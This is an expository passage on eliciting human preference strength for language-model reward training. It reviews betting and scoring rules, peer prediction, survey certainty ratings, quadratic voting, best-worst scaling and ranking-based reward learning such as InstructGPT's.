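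For preference data, this bias would do the most harm at the top of the scale. An annotator who is 99% sure but reports 89% lowers their overall chance of winning by one percentage point, but raises their chance of winning if they turn out to be wrong from 2% to 21%. A developer who converted those reports into reward gaps would get 2.1 instead of 4.6. Annotators who make thousands of comparisons and see their earnings would have plenty of time to learn that reports nearer the middle are safer, as the group with feedback did within a few rounds.

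Hiding the numbers worked best in these experiments, but Danz and colleagues are uneasy about relying on incentives that work only when people don't understand them. They suggest asking for less precision and making mistakes more costly. For instance, a company could ask annotators whether their confidence is above or below 90% instead of asking for an exact probability.

### Swapping the bet for a lottery

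The no-loss card game can be extended to measure degrees of confidence. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy describes a list of choices between a bet that pays $10 if some event happens and a lottery that pays $10 with a stated probability. That probability rises from 0% to 100% down the list. Someone who is 70% sure of the event should prefer the bet when the lottery's probability is less than 70% and the lottery when it is more. The probability at which they switch is their matching probability. The experimenter then draws one row at random and pays according to the choice made there.

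Switching at 60% or 80% would be a mistake. If this person switched at 60%, a draw of 65% would give them a 65% lottery instead of a bet they think has a 70% chance of winning. If they switched at 80%, a draw of 75% would leave them with that bet instead of a 75% lottery. As under the binarized rule, nobody can lose money, and dislike of risk doesn't change the best answer.

In *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory*, Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2014) compared this method with the quadratic rule and with unpaid ratings. They asked 113 students in a Paris laboratory which of two circles contained more dots, and used signal detection theory to calculate how confident each student ought to be. Confidence measured by matching probabilities came closest to the calculated values. The advantage can't come from stronger incentives, because matching probabilities penalises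 small errors even less than the quadratic rule does. If every probability from 0 to 100% is equally likely to come up, switching 10 points too early or too late reduces the chance of winning by only half a percentage point.

The results were less favourable online, where many annotators work. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) found that both the binarized rule and matching probabilities took people more time and effort than unpaid reports and made their answers less accurate. The binarized rule did worse than matching probabilities. People with better probabilistic reasoning made smaller errors with matching probabilities, but not with the binarized rule. For a company hiring a varied online workforce, a clearly worded unpaid question is therefore a strong alternative to either method.

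### What settles a bet on a preference

All these bets need a result to settle them, such as whether the urn is red or blue, or which circle contains more dots. Preferences typically have no "true label", as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, so a company has to choose something else to settle the bet, and that choice will determine what annotators try to predict.

Another annotator's vote is the most obvious substitute. Suppose 30% of annotators usually prefer the more technical of two answers. An annotator who prefers the technical answer in a particular pair may take her own preference as a sign that it is more popular than usual, and guess that 45% of the others will agree. If the company pays her for matching another annotator, she should vote for the plainer answer, which gives her a 55% chance of payment instead of 45%. The data would then overstate support for the majority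 view because minority preferences would go unrecorded.

A company can avoid this by asking the annotator to vote for the answer she prefers, with no money attached, and then to forecast the share of others who will vote the same way. A proper scoring rule can reward the forecast because the other annotators' votes can be observed. A forecast of 45% could serve as a soft label, since it estimates the preference probability that the Bradley-Terry model needs, even when each pair has only one vote. But the forecast measures how much agreement she expects, not how certain she is, and she could forecast well while voting carelessly.

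An annotator's own later choice is a better check on her confidence than other annotators' votes. The company could show her the same pair a week later, with the answers' positions swapped, and pay her according to whether she repeats her vote. This puts no pressure on her to conform, but it rewards habits that are easy to repeat, such as always choosing the longer answer. It also uses up a comparison that could have gone to a new pair.

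### Rewarding unpopular answers

Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist at MIT, proposed a solution in 2004 called the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how common each answer will be. Each answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares, so answers score higher when they are more common than people predicted. Respondents also score higher for accurate predictions.

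The rule relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do, so they should expect the group as a whole to underestimate it. Suppose 40% of annotators vote for B. The B voters predicted that B would get 35% of the vote and the A voters predicted 20%, for a geometric mean of 25%. Each vote for B earns log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. A wins the vote, but its 60% share is lower than predicted, so each vote for A earns about −0.20.

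Prelec proved that if everyone else answers honestly, each respondent also does best by answering honestly. The proof assumes a large group whose members draw similar conclusions from similar opinions. A preference dataset with one vote per pair, or even five, doesn't provide such a group. The scoring is also far harder to explain than the binarized rule, so a company would probably have to ask annotators to trust the scoring.

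Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, can work with as few as two reports. Each person is paid according to how much their answer improves the forecast of another person's answer. In a common version, the payment is the logarithm of the probability of the second person's answer given the first person's report, minus the logarithm of its probability without that report.

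In the earlier example, a vote for the technical answer raises that answer's forecast share from 30% to 45%. If the second annotator also votes for it, the first earns log(0.45/0.30), or 0.41. If not, she earns log(0.55/0.70), or −0.24. Given her beliefs, she earns 0.05 on average by voting honestly and loses 0.06 on average by voting for the plainer answer. This payment therefore slightly favours honesty, whereas simple matching penalised her for an unusual taste.

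This protection disappears if annotators share a shortcut. Suppose they all vote for the longer answer without reading either, and the longer answer comes first half the time. One vote then predicts the next perfectly, and each vote earns log(1/0.5), or 0.69, compared with an average of about 0.02 for honest voting in the example. A forecast that took length into account would remove this gain, but the company would have to anticipate the shortcut.

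None of these substitutes measures preference strength, since, like vote counts, they register only which answer people prefer.

### Bets in language-model training

Few published experiments appear to have human annotators bet on their preferences between language-model answers. The closest recent use of peer prediction, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), uses models instead of people. Several language models answer the same question, and other models estimate how likely each answer is before and after seeing another one. An answer scores well if it makes the others easier to predict, and the score is used to both evaluate and train models. Models can do the probability calculations that human annotators would have to take on trust, but they could also rely on the same shortcuts, especially if they learned from similar data.

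Research on human annotators has focused on paying for quality. *How Humans Help LLMs* notes that a company can't easily judge an annotator by the finished model, because the model's performance is known only late, is noisy and reflects every annotator's work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) instead uses golden questions, which are test items whose answers the company already knows. The company could also use these to settle annotators' bets on their own answers. If annotators couldn't tell which comparisons were tests, they would have a reason to report their confidence honestly on all of them. However, the bets would reward agreement with the company's judgement, and the company probably has firm answers mainly for easy pairs. An annotator's calibration on easy pairs could be a poor predictor of their calibration on close ones, where a soft label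 would differ most from a plain vote.

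## Survey questions about certainty and intensity

A bet needs an outcome to settle it, and preferences rarely have one. Some survey researchers use other checks as a partial substitute. Economists ask one group of people whether they would pay for something, then give a similar group the chance to pay. Political scientists repeat a question a month later, or see whether people who say they care about an issue will give money to it. Researchers have run these checks on two questions that a developer might also ask annotators, which are how certain they are of their answer and how much they care.

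### Saying yes and sending a cheque

Economists use contingent valuation to estimate how much people value things that have no market price, such as a flock of wild birds or a stretch of wilderness. This survey method describes a project and asks whether the respondent would pay a stated sum towards it. People tend to say they would pay more than they actually pay when the request is real, a gap economists call hypothetical bias.

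Champ, Bishop and colleagues (1997), in *Using donation mechanisms to value nonuse benefits from public goods*, measured the gap between hypothetical and real donations by asking people about a plan to remove 40 miles of dirt road from the remote North Rim of the Grand Canyon. Volunteers would do the work, but the park had no money for their food and supplies. An earlier conference paper, *A Comparison of Contingent Values and Actual Willingness to Pay* (Champ, Bishop and colleagues, 1995), describes the experiment in detail. In 1993 the team mailed Wisconsin residents 850 questionnaires asking for a real donation of a stated sum, and another 850 asking whether they would donate if given the chance. In 1994 the team sent more hypothetical requests, and one version also asked people to rate from 1 to 10 how certain they were that they would act as they had said.

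Each person saw only one sum and answered yes or no. Analysts use these answers to estimate the share of people who would pay each possible price, then take the area under that curve as the average amount people would pay. If half of all people would pay up to $10 and the rest nothing, the average is $5.

| Answers counted as yes | Estimated average | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Real donations | $9.18 | $6.08 to $24.38 |
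| Every hypothetical yes | $78.79 | $58.34 to $128.14 |
| Hypothetical yes with a certainty of 10 | $13.95 | $8.44 to $28.72 |

Counting every yes gave an estimate of the roads project's value more than eight times as high as the estimate from donations. Counting only the yes answers from people who rated their certainty at 10 removed most of the difference. At $15 and $50, the share of people who said yes with full certainty did not differ significantly from the share who donated.

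To find out who the extra yes-sayers were, Champ and colleagues also built a statistical model of the people who had received the real request, using their attitudes, income and other answers. It correctly predicted 86% of those people's decisions. They then applied it to 458 people who had received the hypothetical request without a certainty question, and its predictions differed from 26% of the answers. Nine of these people had said no when the model predicted they would pay, and the other 110 or so had said yes when it predicted they would refuse. On nearly every other survey question, this second group answered much like the people who said yes with a certainty below 10. This suggests that people who would not pay often know that they are unsure. However, this compares different groups, because nobody received both requests.

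Blumenschein and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Willingness to Pay Without Bias*, ran a similar test with something people could buy for themselves. They offered people with diabetes a management programme run by pharmacists, which some could actually buy while others only said whether they would. Hypothetical purchases outnumbered real ones, but the two matched when the researchers counted a hypothetical yes only if the person was "definitely sure" of it, rather than "probably sure". *External Validity of Contingent Valuation* lists this study among three field experiments in health economics that made the real and hypothetical offers to different people. All three found that hypothetical answers overstated what people would pay.

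### Where the cut-off goes

The two experiments used different certainty scales, so their cut-offs are hard to compare. But the best cut-off also varies when the scale stays the same. Moore, Bishop and colleagues (2009), in *Accounting for Respondent Uncertainty to Improve Willingness-to-Pay Estimates*, analysed a survey in Madison, Wisconsin, about radio transmitters for young whooping cranes. The hypothetical answers implied an average of $69.38 and the real donations $21.21. Counting only answers with certainty ratings of 8 or more gave the closest match to the real donations, whereas the rule from the Grand Canyon study would have excluded every 8 and 9.

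Moore and colleagues report that the best cut-off in earlier studies ranged from 7 to 10. They call the choice arbitrary when analysts have no payment data, and it is unclear why analysts who have such data would need the hypothetical answers. A developer who trains only on annotators' "very sure" comparisons faces the same difficulty, because a threshold that worked for one set of prompts may be too strict or too lax for another.

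Moore and colleagues' alternative has no cut-off. In their model, each respondent has some chance of actually paying and says yes if that chance exceeds a minimum. The ten certainty ratings divide the range between the minimum and 100%, and the model estimates how much of that range each rating covers. For the cranes, the estimated minimum was only 16%. The estimates imply roughly these meanings for the higher ratings.

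| Certainty rating | Implied chance of really paying |
|---|---|
| 5 | 20 to 25% |
| 7 | 32 to 42% |
| 8 | 42 to 56% |
| 9 | 56 to 75% |
| 10 | 75 to 100% |

An 8 therefore meant about an even chance, which would explain why 8 worked as a cut-off. A developer who turned an 8 into a soft label of 0.80 would have greatly overstated this group's certainty. Moore and colleagues estimated the table from hypothetical answers alone, using an assumed formula for the widths, and did not test other formulas. Even so, the model's average did not differ significantly from the average based on real donations, although it lay between that average and the uncorrected one.

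Real donations are an imperfect standard, because someone may value the cranes highly but let others pay. Champ and colleagues therefore treat donations as a lower bound on a project's value. Kotchen (2015), in *Reconsidering Donations for Nonmarket Valuation*, argues that the reasoning behind this lower bound is incomplete and potentially misleading. The certainty question can help predict who will donate without showing how much anyone values the cranes.

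The certainty rating also doesn't measure preference strength. A person may be completely certain they would give $1 to a project but doubtful about giving $50 to it. The price provides the information about strength, and the certainty question only helps remove answers that people would not act on. If annotators rate their certainty without a price attached, their ratings can help filter answers but can't show how strong their preferences are.

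The wording of a hypothetical question can also matter a great deal. Brown, Champ and colleagues (1996), in *Which response format reveals the truth about donations to a public good?*, asked some people to accept or refuse a stated donation and others to name their own amount. The format affected hypothetical payments far more than real ones. Annotators' judgments are nearly always hypothetical in the sense that annotators won't have to live with the answer they pick.

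### What people do with a rating scale

Surveys commonly measure intensity by asking people to rate how strongly they agree with a statement or how important an issue is to them. One difficulty is response style, a person's habit of using a scale in the same way whatever the question. Some people favour the ends of the scale, some stay near the middle, and some agree with most statements.

King and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, showed that comparing groups' ratings can be badly misleading when the groups use the scale differently. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents rated their own say higher, although Mexico had competitive national elections and China had none. Respondents also rated several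 fictional people on the same scale, and many in China rated themselves below a character with no influence at all. When King and colleagues scored everyone relative to the fictional people, the Mexican respondents scored higher.

For preference data, suppose two annotators agree about every pair of answers, but one uses the whole of a seven-point scale, from −3 to +3, while the other stays between −1 and +1. If a developer uses the ratings as target reward gaps, the first annotator's gaps will be up to three times as large. Dividing each annotator's ratings by their typical size would fix this. But if the second annotator had received closer pairs, the same correction would introduce an error by magnifying differences that really were small.

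A rating scale also lets a respondent mark health care, taxes, schools and defence all "very important", and many issues do matter to many people. But the answers then don't show which issue the respondent would give up to make progress on another, and training a language model involves this kind of trade-off between prompts.

### Asking for direction and then degree

Careful question design can reduce some of the noise. American election researchers long treated party loyalty as more stable than opinions about policy, but their surveys measured the two differently. Respondents first said whether they were Republicans, Democrats or independents, and then how strongly. For policies, they placed themselves on a seven-point scale with words only at the ends. Krosnick and Berent (1990), in *The Impact of Verbal Labeling of Response Alternatives and Branching*, suspected that the format explained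 much of the difference in stability.

In four experiments, people answered questions about party, ideology and several policies, then answered them again one to three months later. Some saw the seven-point scale both times. Others answered in two steps, giving the direction of their view and then its degree, with a verbal label on every option. The two-step answers also sorted people into seven groups. The table shows how often people gave exactly the same answer both times.

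| Respondents | Seven-point scale, words only at the ends | Two steps, every option labelled |
|---|---|---|
| 63 residents of Columbus, Ohio, by telephone | 39% | 62% |
| 494 adults across the United States, by telephone | 44% | 57% |
| 77 students, on paper | 44% | 63% |
| About 70 students, face to face | 59% | 68% |

The face-to-face experiment also included a third group of about 35 students, who used a single seven-point scale with every point labelled. They repeated 58% of their answers, no more than students whose scale had words only at the ends. Krosnick and Berent credited the improvement to the two steps rather than the labels, but the groups were small enough that the labels could have had a modest effect. In this experiment, the two steps helped on questions about party loyalty and social programmes but made essentially no difference on defence spending or Central America.

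The two-step format improved consistency most for people with moderate views. In Columbus, among those who first placed themselves one step from either end of the scale, 62% chose the same point again under the two-step format, compared with 28% under the ordinary scale. The format made no clear difference for people at the very ends. This is encouraging for annotation, because graded labels are most useful if they can separate "slightly better" from "better". In obvious cases, an extreme grade already agrees with a simple vote.

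Easier recall does not seem to explain the greater consistency of the two-step answers. In the paper experiment, 64% of students who had used that format thought they could recall their earlier answers, compared with 39% of the others, but students who thought they remembered were no more consistent than those who did not.

Exact repetition is still a limited standard. If people choose at random among seven equally likely points, their two answers will match 14% of the time. If a format leads them to use only three of the points, the figure rises to 33%, though no one's opinion is clearer. People who habitually tick the end of the scale will also repeat their answers often. Better reliability makes a graded label less noisy but, as with repeated votes, doesn't show how large a preference is.

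In the national survey, Krosnick and Berent gave some respondents an explicit chance to say that they had no opinion. This raised the share who said so by about eight percentage points across four topics, but the remaining respondents' answers were not significantly more reliable. Adding a "no preference" button to an annotation task may therefore lose a developer some votes without removing much noise, as Peirce and Jastrow's results for guesses also suggest.

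### Paying for emphasis

Quadratic voting limits how often respondents can express strong preferences by giving each of them a fixed budget of credits to spend on votes for or against a set of proposals. Casting n votes on a proposal costs n² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, and three cost 9. The method began as a proposal for real elections, but in a survey the credits have no value outside the questionnaire.

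Suppose someone has 100 credits and four issues to spend them on. She cares most about health care, half as much about schools and about taxes, and a quarter as much about parking.

| Issue | Relative strength | Votes | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| Schools | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Taxes | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Parking | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Her votes are proportional to the strength of her preferences because n votes on an issue take n² credits. When she already has n votes, another takes 2n + 1 credits, or roughly 2n. To get the most from her credits, she should keep moving them to wherever the next vote brings the most benefit per credit, until strength divided by 2n is the same for every issue. At that point, n is proportional to strength. Here the ratios 4/16, 2/8 and 1/4 are equal.

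If every vote took one credit, she would do best to put all 100 on health care, and the survey would show only her favourite issue. If the credits required rose faster than the square of the number of votes, such as n³ credits for n votes, her votes would be more equal than her preferences.

This reasoning assumes that each vote on an issue is worth the same to her as the last, and that she spends the credits as if the votes had consequences. Votes in an election can change the outcome, but survey respondents may have other aims, such as making a point or finishing quickly, so researchers need to check whether their votes are related to anything outside the survey.

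### Whether the votes predict anything

In *Quadratic Voting in the Wild*, Quarfoot and colleagues (2017) gave different groups comparable surveys on public policy, using either quadratic voting or Likert scales, which run from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Likert answers clustered at the two ends and in the middle, while the quadratic votes were closer to a bell curve, with many moderate positions and few extreme ones.

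The smoother curve is partly a result of the limit on credits, so it may not be a more faithful picture of opinion. With ten issues and 100 credits, a person who feels equally strongly about everything can cast only three votes on each. Extreme positions are rare partly because 100 credits rarely cover more than one. The comparison shows that quadratic voting makes people distinguish between issues that they would otherwise rate the same. Deciding whether those distinctions are real requires other evidence of what people care about.

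*"I Can Show What I Really Like"* (Cheng et al., 2021) compared quadratic voting with Likert ratings in two experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One asked about social causes and compared the answers with how participants divided a donation among charities. The other asked which aspects of video and audio quality mattered most and compared the answers with choices that had real consequences for the participants. In both, quadratic votes matched participants' behavior more closely than Likert ratings did, if the voting budget was large enough.

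The need for a large budget makes sense because people can buy only whole votes. With nine causes and 36 credits, somebody who cares about all the causes equally can buy two votes for each, with no credits left over. This leaves little room to distinguish a cause that matters somewhat more than average from one that matters much more.

Dividing a donation is also a budgeting task, so it resembles quadratic voting more than it resembles a set of separate ratings. Some of quadratic voting's advantage could come from that resemblance. This may not matter much for training a language model, since developers also want to know which improvement people would choose when they can't have both. But the donation experiment can't show whether quadratic votes would predict behaviour that doesn't involve dividing a budget.

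In *Who Cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten randomly assigned people to different survey formats and compared their answers with political actions that required some sacrifice, such as donating to a cause. Quadratic votes predicted these actions better than Likert items did. Likert items are weakest where opinion is polarised, because many people choose the same extreme answer even though only some of them would act on it. Quadratic voting's budget can distinguish between two equally firm supporters of gun control when one would give up progress on other issues for it and the other cares more about immigration.

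### Comparing comparisons

The same property could be useful for preference data. On an ordinary graded scale, an annotator may mark both a corrected spelling error and a corrected medical error "much better". Suppose instead that the annotator has 100 credits for a batch of 20 comparisons. Casting 9 votes for the medical correction uses 81 credits, which leaves exactly enough for one vote on each of the other 19 comparisons, including the spelling correction. The annotator has now indicated that the medical correction matters nine times as much as the spelling one. This required comparing across prompts, which annotators don't have to do when they cast a simple vote or give a separate grade for each pair.

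The number 9 is meaningful only within that batch. If four of the 20 comparisons in a second batch involve equally serious medical errors, and the annotator still spends one vote on each of the others, the budget allows only four or five votes on each medical answer. A developer who combined the batches without adjustment would conclude that medical errors matter about half as much in the second. Repeating a few comparisons in every batch would help the developer adjust for this. If an annotator gives a repeated comparison four votes in one batch and two in another, the developer can double all of that annotator's votes in the second. The correction is only as accurate as the repeated votes, and whole-number votes make the ratios coarse.

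### Comparing people

A fixed budget cannot put different people's preferences on a common scale. Suppose Dev has the same priorities as the respondent with four issues but cares ten times as much about each. His budget and the relative strengths of his preferences are the same, so he also casts 8, 4, 4 and 2 votes, and the difference in intensity does not appear in the data.

The budget can also reverse a comparison between two people. Suppose Ella cares about health care only half as much as Dev does, and about nothing else on the list. She has no reason to save credits for other issues, so she puts all 100 on health care and casts 10 votes to his 8. The votes rank her above Dev even though she cares less. This does not contradict the finding that quadratic votes predict who will act, because someone with a single priority may well be more likely to act on it than someone with several.

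More questions of the same kind would not solve the problem, because Dev and the person who shares his priorities will make the same choice whatever trade-off a survey offers between the four issues. Choices between whole models have the same limit, since Whitfill and Slocum's result leaves one positive multiplier undetermined. That multiplier doesn't affect which model is best for one person, but it determines how much each person's preferences count when there are several people.

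The method that King and colleagues used for China and Mexico assumes that everyone sees a fictional person's situation in the same way, so any difference in ratings must come from how people use the scale. Preference strength can't be calibrated this way, because no answer can be assumed to matter equally to everyone. An annotator with a chronic illness may give an accurate medical answer more votes than a healthy colleague does because the answer matters more to them. If a developer rescaled the votes until the two annotators agreed on that answer, the correction would erase this real difference along with any difference in response style.

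Equal budgets give every annotator the same total influence. A developer can defend this as a fair way to combine people's views, as one can defend giving each citizen one vote. But it is a decision about how much each annotator's preferences should count, and the votes provide no evidence that annotators care equally.

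## Rankings and best-worst choices

A ranking carries some information about the strength of preferences, even though annotators don't express strength in numbers as they do with quadratic votes. If an annotator ranks three answers in the order A, B, C, the gap in preference between A and C must be larger than the gap between A and B or between B and C, because it includes both.

A ranking doesn't show how much better one response is than the next. Suppose A gives correct medical advice, B and C both give dangerous advice, and B is better than C only because it has one fewer spelling error. The large difference is between A and B. If B's advice were also correct and A were better only in its spelling, the large difference would be between B and C, but the ranking would still be A, B, C.

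Labeling the gap between A and C as the larger one also doesn't help train a reward model. The model gives each answer a single score, so that gap is always the sum of the two smaller gaps. Rankings are attractive mainly because they produce many comparisons at once.

### A formula for whole rankings

The Plackett-Luce model, named after the statistician Robin Plackett and the psychologist Duncan Luce, extends the Bradley-Terry formula from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best answer from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. Each answer has a weight of e^r, where r is its score. The chance of picking an answer is its weight divided by the total weight of the answers still available. If A, B and C have scores a, b and c,

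P(A, B, C) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c) × e^b / (e^b + e^c)

For example, scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 give weights of 6, 3 and 1.

| Ranking | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6/10 × 3/4 | 45% |
| A, C, B | 6/10 × 1/4 | 15% |
| B, A, C | 3/10 × 6/7 | 26% |
| B, C, A | 3/10 × 1/7 | 4% |
| C, A, B | 1/10 × 6/9 | 7% |
| C, B, A | 1/10 × 3/9 | 3% |

A comes before B in 67% of rankings, exactly as Bradley-Terry predicts for weights of 6 and 3.

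If 100 annotators produced rankings in these proportions, a developer could infer the weights. A single ranking can't determine them, just as a single vote can't determine a reward gap, because the size of a gap is still inferred from how often people disagree.

### Picking the best and worst of four

Putting a long list in order is tedious. In best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere developed in 1991, people see a few items at a time, usually four, and pick only the highest and the lowest on some quality. If someone picks A as best and D as worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C both beat D. One answer gives the order of every pair except B and C, or five of the six pairs. Each item appears in several sets of four, and its score is the share of times people picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst.

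Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale. Online workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. Both methods used the same number of annotations, 20 for every term. To measure reliability, they randomly split each method's annotations in half, scored the terms separately from each half, and correlated the two rankings.

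| Terms | Best-worst scaling | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a modal verb, such as "might" | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Phrases with a negation | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong" | 0.79 | 0.17 |

The advantage was small for single words and large for phrases that take some thought. Individual workers also used the rating scale inconsistently. When they rated the same term twice, minutes or days apart, they changed their rating 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points.

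Best-worst scaling reached a reliability of 0.95 with three annotations per term, while the rating scale needed ten. However, each best-worst annotation was a question about four terms, so workers read each term 12 times in total, compared with ten times for the ratings. The extra reading hardly matters for words, but an annotator comparing long answers from a language model spends much of the time reading, so the advantage could disappear. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also did not measure how much mental effort each kind of question took.

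Researchers have since used the method on longer text. The *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) applied it to whole tweets. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) used 718 sets of four sentences to score the intensity of the praise in each sentence, then checked language models' intensity ratings against those scores.

Even very reliable best-worst scores may not reflect how far apart items are. Suppose people never make mistakes and each set of four is a random draw from a large collection. An item that is better than 90% of the collection will be the best of its four 73% of the time (0.9³) and the worst 0.1% of the time (0.1³). Its score, the difference between these two rates, will be about 0.73 whether it is barely or vastly better than the item below it.

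### InstructGPT's rankings

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used rankings to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 annotators rated four to nine answers to each prompt from 1 to 7, then ranked them, and were encouraged to mark ties when two answers were about equally good. OpenAI split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. It then dropped the ties and trained the reward model with the standard Bradley-Terry loss, which does not use the ratings.

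Pairs from the same ranking are closely related. An annotator who puts an answer last out of nine makes one judgement, but the data then contain eight losses for that answer. If the judgement was a mistake, all eight are wrong. Separate votes can also form a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a ranking can't. With the weights of 6, 3 and 1 above, three independent votes would form a circle one time in seven.

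When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each of nine answers could contribute to eight separate updates, so one pass was much like repeating the data, and this model tended to overfit when it saw data more than once. OpenAI fixed the problem by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same update and averaging their losses. The reward model then had to process each answer only once, and its accuracy on new comparisons improved greatly. Lambert points out that averaging also stops prompts with many answers from dominating. Without it, a ranking of nine answers would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

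Averaging doesn't recover how much better one answer is than another, because a win for first place over ninth counts the same as a win for first over second. Suppose a reward model could fit every ranking of three answers perfectly but had to keep its scores between 0 and 1. The loss would be lowest with the best answer at 1, the worst at 0 and the middle one at 0.5, whether the annotator thought the middle answer was nearly perfect or nearly useless. In practice, a reward model also learns from similar answers to other prompts, which can pull the middle score towards a better value. The ratings that OpenAI's annotators had just given might have helped too, if people's ratings and rankings agree.

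### When ratings and rankings disagree

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and choices for the same answers, from people and from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo model. Judges giving ratings scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, while judges making choices picked between two answers or called them equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into choices, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4, and equal ratings made a tie. The converted ratings differed from the direct choices for about 60% of pairs.

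| Result for a pair | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same answer | 27% | 14% |
| Both give a tie | 13% | 28% |
| Only one gives a tie | 45% | 49% |
| The formats favour opposite answers | 14% | 9% |

Most disagreements were ties in one format only, and reversals were much rarer. Still, among pairs where both formats produced a winner, people rated one item higher but chose the other about a third of the time.

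Much of this could be ordinary disagreement between annotators. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's choices matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. By the same scoring, people's ratings matched their choices 63% of the time. The comparison is rough, because a majority of three is steadier than a single judgement, but it gives little reason to think that changing the format adds much disagreement.

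Some evidence suggests that people apply different standards when rating answers than when choosing between them. In one example, annotators choosing between two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those giving ratings marked the dense answer down. The evaluation format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people chose between these answers and those of an older OpenAI model, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate from 33.9% to 45.1%, and the one trained on ratings raised it to 39.2%. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, a difference too small to mean much with 553 prompts.

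Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled study, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, in which the same experts both compared and rated the same 150 Chinese paintings. The experts agreed more when comparing paintings (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when rating them from 1 to 5 (0.697), and the advantage remained when both formats had the same number of judgements. But comparisons alone could not place the paintings on the five-point scale. Two methods of converting comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.28 points, which fell to 0.16 when the researchers fixed the scale using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Ratings could help with language models in the same way, by supplying a scale that applies across prompts. Annotators' response styles would still affect that scale, as they would in HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which annotators rated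 answers individually.

Language models that act as judges show the same kind of conflict. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B's scores and choices conflicted on 23% of pairs, counting a tie in only one format as a conflict. The paper attributes much of this to coarse scales, which give answers of different quality the same score. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), a small study of two OpenAI models, found that they regularly picked winners even though their scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10 on average. Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of similar quality, and the average scores were above 9, so the scale left little room to show that one was better.

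Ratings and rankings agree more closely when many judgements are averaged. For one collection of texts in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), experts' direct scores correlated at 0.85 with Bradley-Terry scores based on other people's comparisons. A developer can therefore expect ratings and rankings to give a similar overall order, but the difference between two individual ratings may be an unreliable measure of preference strength.

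### Gaps that come from the sampling

Developers often pick one or two answers instead of collecting a full ranking. In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N answers to a prompt and a judge picks the best. The developer then pairs the winner with either a random answer from the rest or the worst one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what reward gaps the Bradley-Terry loss produces from these pairs.

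They assume a judge who never makes a mistake, and start with a simplified version in which the losing answer is a fresh draw from the same language model. The judge never compared this answer with the winner, so it will sometimes be the better of the two. The data therefore contain reversals that have nothing to do with the judge's doubt, and training with the Bradley-Terry loss sets the gap between the two answers' scores according to how often these reversals occur.

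In this version, an answer's learned score is the log of the ratio between its chance of being the winner and its chance of being generated at all. Let F be the share of the model's answers that are no better than a given answer. If the model can generate so many different answers that no single one is likely, the gap between an answer at F and a worse one at F′ is approximately

(N − 1) × log(F / F′)

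The table applies this to two answers at the 90th and 45th percentiles of what the model generates. The last column uses a second version that Pukdee and colleagues analysed, in which the loser is the worst of another N answers.

| Candidates (N) | Gap when the loser is a random answer | Gap when the loser is the worst of N |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1 | 7.2 |
| 8 | 4.9 | 16.8 |
| 16 | 10.4 | 36.0 |

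The gap depends on the answers' percentiles, the number of candidates and the choice of loser, but not on how much better one answer is than the other.

Percentiles in turn depend on which model generated the candidates. If a different model rarely produces anything between these two answers, they might fall at its 90th and 80th percentiles. With four candidates and a random loser, the gap would then drop from 2.1 to about 0.35, even though neither answer has changed.

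In practice, the loser usually comes from the same N candidates as the winner. A perfect judge would then never produce a reversal, and the gaps would grow without limit unless the developer restricted the scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with restricted scores, the learned gaps approach those of the simplified versions as N increases. The formulas are therefore more accurate for large N. Real judges' mistakes would also change the gaps.

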